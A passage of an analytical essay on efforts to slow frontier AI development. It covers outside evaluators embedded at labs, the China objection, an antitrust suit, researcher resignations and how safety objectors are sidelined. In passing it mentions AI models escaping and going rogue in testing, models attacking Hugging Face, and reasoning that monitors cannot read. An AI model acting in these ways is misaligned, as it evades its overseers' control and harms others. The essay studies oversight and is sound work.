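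That fear is reasonable, but it is also a serious obstacle to joint restraint, because the details that would best convince a rival that Anthropic is being careful may also help the rival catch up. METR was allowed to reveal that it had relied on redacted material, which is better than silence, but a suspicious competitor would still have to take its word.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 22 September it said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes all four but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. METR,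 for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can choose what to investigate within that run.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

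Employees have their own reasons to be wary of outside evaluators. A careless remark could end up in a public report, and anyone who learns a company's training methods could leak them. The restriction on conversations may therefore encourage staff to speak more freely, but it also gives the company some control over what objectors can tell the public through an evaluator. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets.

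Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the idea of embedded evaluators is close to a sham. He argues that METR has too few staff, that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI labs, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

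Gyges is right about authority, but he asks too much of a first step. Monitoring boards in drug trials also have little formal power, yet they are influential. Unlike embedded evaluators, they see the results independently and apply a limit fixed in advance. An embedded evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show, and the company has not agreed to stop at any particular result.

Rivals could also inspect each other. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes one such attempt. A competitor has a strong incentive to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them and to learn what it can from the inspection.

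### The objection about China

Even a perfect agreement among American labs would leave out China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who objected on 12 September that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei had already conceded part of this point, writing that the lead of US companies limits how far democracies can slow down, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down more than that.

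If American labs slow down while Chinese labs continue as before, the time the Americans gain for safety work equals the lead they give up. For example, if the Americans are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, their lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. They make six months' worth of progress in that year, so they have gained six months. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, in which they make 18 months' worth of progress, and the gain is again six months.

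This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese labs learn partly by copying American ones, an American slowdown also slows them, and it can gain the Americans more time than the length of their lead. Willison notes that Anthropic has complained of "industrial-scale distillation", meaning that other developers train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's.

China is a harder problem than Russia was in 2020, because no regulator can keep a foreign AI model from changing the balance of power. This limits how long an American slowdown could last, but a short one could still be useful. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. American labs could gain that time on their own only if their lead over China were that long. Otherwise, they would need an agreement with China.

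### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competition. Unlike Sacks, Karpf (2026) wants the government to regulate AI companies and doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

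The suspicion is fair, because a rule that slows every company equally preserves the leader's position, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a policy can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right. Altman and Musk also endorsed the idea, even though a freeze would have left them behind. Refusing Sacks's dare would not prove bad faith, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff. Embedded evaluators are a better test of sincerity, because a lab can admit them without losing much time.

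On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the essay and the replies of 12 September amounted to an agreement among competitors to develop AI more slowly than competition would lead them to, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

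The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and the vagueness of the replies may help the companies. A detailed pact with speed limits and penalties would do far more for safety but would also be much easier to attack in court. The vaccine makers ran less risk in 2020 because they promised to meet a regulator's standard and did not set a pace of their own.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before it began. That may be true of admitting evaluators, but it is doubtful for a joint limit on speed. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for rules or for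 an exemption. A law could give the labs the legal protection they lack and punish any lab that broke the limit.

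## Resignations, petitions and the threat to leave

Researchers who want their lab to slow down do not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. They can threaten to resign, which makes it more expensive for the company to go ahead. Let D be the loss that managers expect from departures if they take the dangerous step. The earlier inequality then becomes

p × r × H × (1 − q) + D > L

The discount for what rivals might do, 1 − q, does not apply to D. A company that loses its best engineers bears that loss even if a competitor would have caused the same harm anyway. The threat to leave can therefore change the decision of a chief executive who fully accepts the futility argument.

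In the earlier example, waiting averted an expected $50 million of harm and cost $80 million, so the company had reason to launch. Suppose 20 researchers now threaten to resign if it launches. Managers think there is a 40 percent chance they mean it, and replacing each would cost $5 million. D is 20 × 0.4 × $5 million = $40 million. This raises the left side to $90 million, which exceeds the $80 million cost of waiting, so the company should wait. If only one researcher makes the threat, D is $2 million and the company still has reason to launch.

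A threat to leave is stronger when it comes from people with scarce skills, who are more expensive to replace. Its strength grows faster than the number of people making it, because a team can cover for one missing colleague but not for most of its members. Managers are also more likely to believe the threat when those people have somewhere else to go. And the objectors need a specific demand, since someone who resigns over a company's general direction gives it no way to avoid the loss.

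Staff can use the same power against caution. If they would leave because the company waited, their departure adds to L instead.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google began working on it in 2017, but many employees found out only in early 2018. That spring, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

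On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would keep doing other work for the military.

The protest very probably caused Google's decision. It came first, Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and no other cause is obvious. But Google was not giving up much. Its parent company had revenues of about $110 billion in 2017, and the contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million, although some managers hoped it would lead to far larger ones. A dozen resignations were also a small loss. The 4,000 signatures mattered more, because they suggested how many more employees might leave, and AI engineers could easily find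 work at a competitor.

The Pentagon continued with other contractors, so anyone who had hoped to keep AI out of drone warfare had failed. This was not a defeat for employees who did not want to build weapons themselves.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles by citing global competition in AI, in which they thought democracies should lead. Google had more to lose by forgoing such work than it did in 2018, and the employees had won only a promise, which Google could withdraw on its own.

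### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. On Tuesday, the company announced his return. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most of the old board left, and more business-minded directors replaced them.

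The staff's threat to leave was strong because OpenAI could not train models without them, nearly all of them acted together, their demands were clear, and Microsoft had guaranteed them jobs. The board could dismiss the chief executive, a power no monitoring board or risk officer has, but its decision to do so lasted only five days.

It is less clear that Altman was dismissed over safety. *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Slashdot's summary of an Atlantic article, reports that he had seemed to be trying to get around safety processes to move faster. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told three directors that Altman should not "have the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence. But Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days after the dismissal, said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever backed the dismissal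 but then signed the staff's letter.

Many signers admired Altman, feared that OpenAI would collapse, or hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at $86 billion. They were not voting on how careful OpenAI should be, but their threat to leave still removed most of the directors who had tried to restrain Altman. Employees who own shares have a financial interest in speed, so a board that wants to slow a company down needs to persuade them before it acts.

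### Bargaining power in 2026

By 2026 some of the best-paid researchers were using their position to argue for caution. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for top researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An investor in OpenAI told her that AI companies' chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such people.

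OpenAI changed its politics in several ways that these researchers wanted:

- It backed a transparency bill in Illinois.
- It backed a California bill on independent audits at the last moment.
- Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a further donation of $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers had criticized the group in public.

OpenAI staff told Curi that they had helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company's spokesperson agreed that there was "a lot of debate" inside but said that its own technology, and how quickly that was advancing, ultimately drove its policies. Curi's sources gave a third explanation, that executives decided to shape the rules instead of fighting them because a public backlash was growing and some regulation had come to look inevitable.

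The evidence for staff influence is strongest for the donation, because researchers had attacked that particular group and Brockman then withheld money from it. OpenAI might have backed the two bills without staff pressure if it expected regulation anyway. All three concessions also required little of OpenAI and delayed no model, so they are weak evidence of whether the same researchers could stop a launch. OpenAI also showed that its tolerance had limits when it dismissed three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

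### The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, employees of the two competitors supported Anthropic in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous killing without human oversight. More than 450 people had signed when Engadget reported on it, almost 400 of them from Google. About half withheld their names.

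The letter's signers accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". This describes an assurance game, and a public appeal by the staff of both companies might supply some of the trust it requires. The signers made a specific demand but did not threaten any action if their employers ignored it.

Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and soon afterwards announced a deal for the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models in classified systems. The Daily Beast, citing CNN, reported that the deal included guardrails similar to those Anthropic had asked for. Its reported terms therefore kept to both limits in the letter. But OpenAI had not stood together with Anthropic, because the deal gave the Pentagon another supplier and less reason to compromise.

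Anthropic kept its two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a later note quoted by Futurism, Amodei called them narrow exceptions and stressed how much the company and the Pentagon had in common. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal. The researchers may have made it harder for Amodei to give way, but there is little reason to think they changed his mind, because he had already taken the same position publicly.

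### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. The post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million views.

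Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI when he attacked both companies.

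His colleagues gave the warning much of its weight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, attributes the post's enormous reach to these replies. A Wall Street Journal interview published 18 minutes before the post and public alarm over AI models escaping that summer must have helped too.

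Hirschman expected people who leave to take their complaints with them. Here one departure led people who were staying to speak up.

But if Marks is right, Coxon was telling Anthropic's leaders something they already believed. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In terms of the inequality, these companies' leaders already accept a high p and go ahead because of q and L, so another warning about the danger gives them no new reason to stop.

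Coxon suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, so Forlini's (2026) complaint that he failed to explain what anyone should do is slightly unfair. Coxon also urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions. But he did not name the conditions or propose that people resign together if managers refused them, so managers had no specific demand to meet and could not estimate the consequences of refusing.

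Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The uproar may well have affected when and how he published, but the plan itself probably had other origins, since both reasons Amodei gave for it predated the resignation, as did the July statement by employees of several labs. The plan also stopped short of the temporary ban that Coxon had raised.

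At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first. This is close to what Coxon wanted, but nearly three months passed between the two events, and there was other pressure in that time, including the demands in Congress and the arrival of outside evaluators.

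### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson was behind the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this method becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue in testing.

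Robinson blamed the pace of work more than his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. He proposed a remedy from nuclear power, which *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes as slow, careful planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. This is more useful than a general warning because OpenAI could hire people who know how to do it. But it would also slow down a company that, in Robinson's words, "sprints from one launch to the next".

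OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitored its models. These measures do not show that Robinson's departure had an effect. On 22 September, eleven days before the essay, OpenAI had already promised to let outside groups test its models during training. It also shelved the launch of a model that had failed OpenAI's safety tests in the same week as the essay, and Constantin's report on the day the essay appeared already mentions this. Robinson may have influenced either decision by speaking up while he still worked there, but that would not be an effect of his resignation.

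### What the objectors lose by leaving

A person who resigns no longer sees test results, reviews drafts or hears about a launch before the public does. Robinson will have to base his next warning on published reports that someone else now writes. His former colleagues have one fewer ally in the next argument.

Suppose 60 of a lab's 200 researchers want it to slow down, and half of those 60 resign. The share of researchers who want to slow down falls from 30 percent to 18 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. Managers may then find it easier to tell themselves that the staff support them.

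Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He said the departures had not been coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Because they left one at a time, the company had months to adjust. If they had all threatened to leave on the same day unless OpenAI met a particular demand, it would have had to respond.

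The best-known of these departures were those of Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team. The team worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Lawfare reports that OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately after they left. Their exit was probably not the only cause, since Leike said the team had already been struggling to get enough computing power. Staying does not always protect a team either. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team in early 2026, while the team's leader stayed on as "chief futurist".

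Leaving makes more sense for someone who has already lost the argument internally, or who can do more elsewhere. The most consequential example is Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that its founders, led by Amodei, quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021. They gained the authority to decide how a frontier lab operates, which almost no objector has. Their departure also removed many of OpenAI's most safety-minded leaders.

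In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely. Amodei's defence is that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators is some evidence for this. But OpenAI has also had to compete with Anthropic for customers, and Coxon left because he thought Anthropic's belief that nobody else would act responsibly had trapped it in the race. The founders' decision was certainly not a way of slowing the race, and whether it made the world safer depends on how much slower OpenAI would have gone without them as rivals, which nobody can measure.

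### When AI writes the code

Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' code. A lab that relies on AI for most of its code may care less if its programmers leave. In the example at the start of this section, if AI reduced the cost of replacing each researcher from $5 million to $1 million, D would fall from $40 million to $8 million, and the company would go ahead despite the same 20 threats.

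*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a more general argument of this kind. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work instead, refusing has much less effect. The paper is mainly about a small group seizing power, but the reasoning also applies to a company whose staff object to a training run.

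So far the most sought-after researchers seem to have kept their leverage. Curi found them unusually powerful in October 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and notice when a result is wrong, and very few people do this well. AI may therefore weaken petitions by thousands of ordinary engineers, like the one at Google in 2018, well before it weakens a threat to leave by a dozen leading scientists. A group that small can organize more easily, although the company can also more easily pay its members to stay.

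## How objections are received and objectors sidelined

Most objectors never resign or threaten to. They tell a manager that something looks dangerous and carry on working. The manager's reaction affects both the current decision and whether anyone speaks up next time.

### What managers think of people who challenge them

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), management researcher Ethan Burris compared employees who suggested changing an established practice or plan with those who suggested preserving what the organization already did. In a field study and two experiments, managers tended to rate the employees who suggested changes as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas. They also saw these employees as less loyal and more threatening.

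The field study alone could not rule out that weak employees simply complain more. The experiments make that explanation less likely, because Burris controlled which kind of suggestion people heard. A request to postpone a launch is almost by definition a challenge. Leaders in a race probably react more harshly, because those who think their company's survival is at stake have more reason to value loyalty, but Burris did not test this.

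An organization might try to avoid the problem by appointing a devil's advocate, whom nobody can call disloyal because arguing against the plan is the job. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three versions of the role. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three, even when the devil's advocate held the opinion she had to argue. People seem to think harder about a disagreement when someone is taking a risk by voicing it. If so, a company cannot replace its objectors with an appointed one, although a devil's advocate may still be better than silence.

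An idea often survives a manager's first refusal. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021), in *The Voice Cultivation Process*, followed a team at a health clinic for more than two years and tracked about 200 ideas raised by lower-ranking members. Some ideas that the team initially rejected went into practice because colleagues repeated them in later meetings, developed them, vouched for them, showed that they could work, or brought up the problems they were meant to solve. Robert Peurifoy's bomb safety proposals survived sixteen years of refusals in much the same way, with a whole staff at Sandia to repeat them.

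The study suggests why sidelining objectors can do more damage than just refusing them. An objector who loses an argument but keeps a job, a budget and some allies can try again later. However, the clinic was not racing competitors, and most of the ideas were about everyday work.

### Whistleblowers and ethics staff

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, more than the main financial regulator or the companies' auditors did. Of the employees whose names were known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

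That figure relies on the employees' own accounts and covers only frauds that became public, so it may leave out employees whose managers quietly thanked them for reporting a problem early. Fraud also differs from a launch that might be dangerous, because an executive who faces prison has far more to fear from an employee than an executive who faces a delay. The 82 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a typical objector, but it shows that being right offers little protection.

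Technology companies have employees whose job is to raise objections. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the industry. They described three obstacles:

- **Launches.** Product teams worked towards release dates, and an ethics concern that came up late looked like an obstruction.
- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded what they could count, and it is hard to count a harm that did not happen.
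- **Reorganizations.** Frequent changes to teams cut ethics staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on.

Ethics staff had few formal procedures, so raising an issue became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. But reorganizations matter for judging motives, because they can weaken objectors even when nobody intends it.

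### Removing the person: Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. By 1953 he no longer chaired it, but he was still a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission and needed a security clearance. That November William Borden, who had run the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. In December Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, told him that the commission was suspending his clearance.

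Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had handled the scientists' petition in 1945, signed the charges against Oppenheimer. Most concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s. One alleged that he had continued to oppose the hydrogen bomb after President Truman approved it.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but advised by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The board's majority called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about giving him a future role. On 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire, the commission agreed by four votes to one. Strauss, writing for the commission's majority, based the decision on Oppenheimer's associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, and said it did not rest on the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth,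 who had also opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, cast the only vote for him.

The case involved a real security violation. In 1943 a friend told Oppenheimer of a possible way to pass information to the Soviets, and Oppenheimer later lied to security officers about it. At the hearing he called his account to them a "cock-and-bull story". An ordinary employee might well have lost a clearance for this.

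But the commission had known about most of this evidence in 1947, when it reviewed Oppenheimer's file and let him keep his clearance. Strauss was one of the commissioners who approved it. By 1954 the country was more afraid of Communists, and Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of Strauss. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Strauss. His lawyers could not see some of the documents the government's counsel used. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

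Retaliation was very probably a large part of the reason for the hearing. The hearing came too late to affect Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, made more than four years earlier. But it affected later advice by showing other scientists that the government might one day treat their opinions as evidence against them.

### Abolishing the channel: Nixon and his science advisers

The President's Science Advisory Committee was harder to intimidate because most of its members had careers in universities or industry and could risk annoying a president. Eisenhower had set it up in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1969 the committee recommended renouncing biological weapons, and Richard Nixon liked the advice.

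The committee's members were less helpful to Nixon on the supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already testing Concorde, the Soviet Union had its own version, and Nixon wanted an American one. In 1969 Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and committee member, led a review that recommended ending government support for the project. The administration kept the report confidential and went ahead. Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress in 1970, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Current and former committee members also criticized Nixon's plans for a missile defence system.

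In early 1973, after his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and appointed nobody to replace them. He also abolished the White House science office and gave the role of science adviser to the head of the National Science Foundation, who already had a full-time job.

The official reason for cutting the science office was that the White House staff had grown too large. The same plan abolished separate offices for space policy and emergency planning, so this reason was at least partly genuine. Nixon might have cut the science office even if Garwin had kept quiet. But Garwin, as an adviser, had helped defeat one of the president's projects, which gave Nixon little reason to spare the office.

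Nixon also lost advice he might have wanted, since the independence of the committee's members had given its support weight in 1969. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976.

Garwin's side won the argument about the supersonic transport, but Nixon later abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. An objector who gets a decision reversed by going over a leader's head may make it harder for anyone to object from inside later.

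### Starving the team: Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team needed that computing power to train and test models. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more and that the team had never received close to the promised share.

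OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, 20 percent of the company's 2023 total, while that total was growing quickly. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10 percent of it after one year and 2.5 percent after three. OpenAI also set no yearly minimum, so it could have given the team very little at first and truthfully said that the four years were not over.

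Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. When Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

A team can be left short of computing power even if nobody dislikes it. Chips were scarce, customers were waiting, and a manager who gave the next available machines to a product might have refused any long-term research project in the same way. The allocation records would show whether this happened. If every research team received about half of what it had asked for, the shortage explains why Superalignment got so little, but if other teams received most of what they had asked for, OpenAI had decided that Superalignment's work mattered less than it had announced.

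Either way, the team had fewer results to show. Objectors without experiments have to rely on general warnings, which managers find easier to dismiss. Platformer describes a familiar sequence at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in such a team and gradually cut its funding, some members complain publicly, and the company dissolves the team while saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

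### Dispersing the team: Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its areas, such as biological and cyber risks. No one appears to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

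OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the leaders responsible for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The company and the newspaper seem to agree on who does what, but not on whether those people still form a team.

A good argument for the change is that specialists who sit with the engineers can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a central team can end up filing warnings nobody acts on. OpenAI also slowed work on a model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so the company could evidently still act on a warning after the change.

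The argument against placing safety staff inside product teams is that there may no longer be a single group that sees all of a model's risks together. These staff also depend on colleagues who want to launch, as Boeing's authorized representatives did. A shared head of safety partly answers this objection if she has enough standing to overrule the product teams.

OpenAI described taking Preparedness apart as streamlining, and the business reasons are plausible. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, Altman had told staff to drop "side quests", and it had also closed its video app. But The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and that count omits the mission alignment team, which OpenAI dissolved earlier in 2026. A single reorganization would be weak evidence of a company's attitude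 to objectors, but after four, OpenAI's safety staff have good reason to doubt that the next team will last, whatever the motive for each change.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

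All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, the outside evaluator that had worked on that investigation. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

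Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account a day earlier. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they denied any wrongdoing. The table combines the letter with their other statements. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of the reasons in the third column.

| Researcher | Relevant work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
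|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules |
| Wang | Co-led work on making the case that models are safe | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
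| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |

On 1 September The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. Safety researchers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which becomes impossible if the model does more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI tried to find the source of the leak, and its security staff suspected the three researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

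EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which also draws on the Journal, reports that some of the dismissed researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. They had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI considered unapproved, though the company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three deny being the source of the article and say it harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

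OpenAI's case is stronger than its vague statements suggest. A company looking for a leak would naturally worry about disappearing messages to an outsider, whatever they contained. OpenAI also had reason to fear spies. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes another employee, who allegedly planted the device in a conference room. 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement on pacing AI, so asking for a slowdown was evidently not enough by itself to get someone dismissed.

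The researchers also have a reasonable case. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only verbally. Nobody had raised the rumour about a board-level memo with them, so they had no chance to answer it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, so the company itself was encouraging extensive contact with outsiders. In such a job, it could be hard to tell helpful candour from a violation.

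They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised in September. This counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside evaluators, although members of Congress were watching the company by then. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

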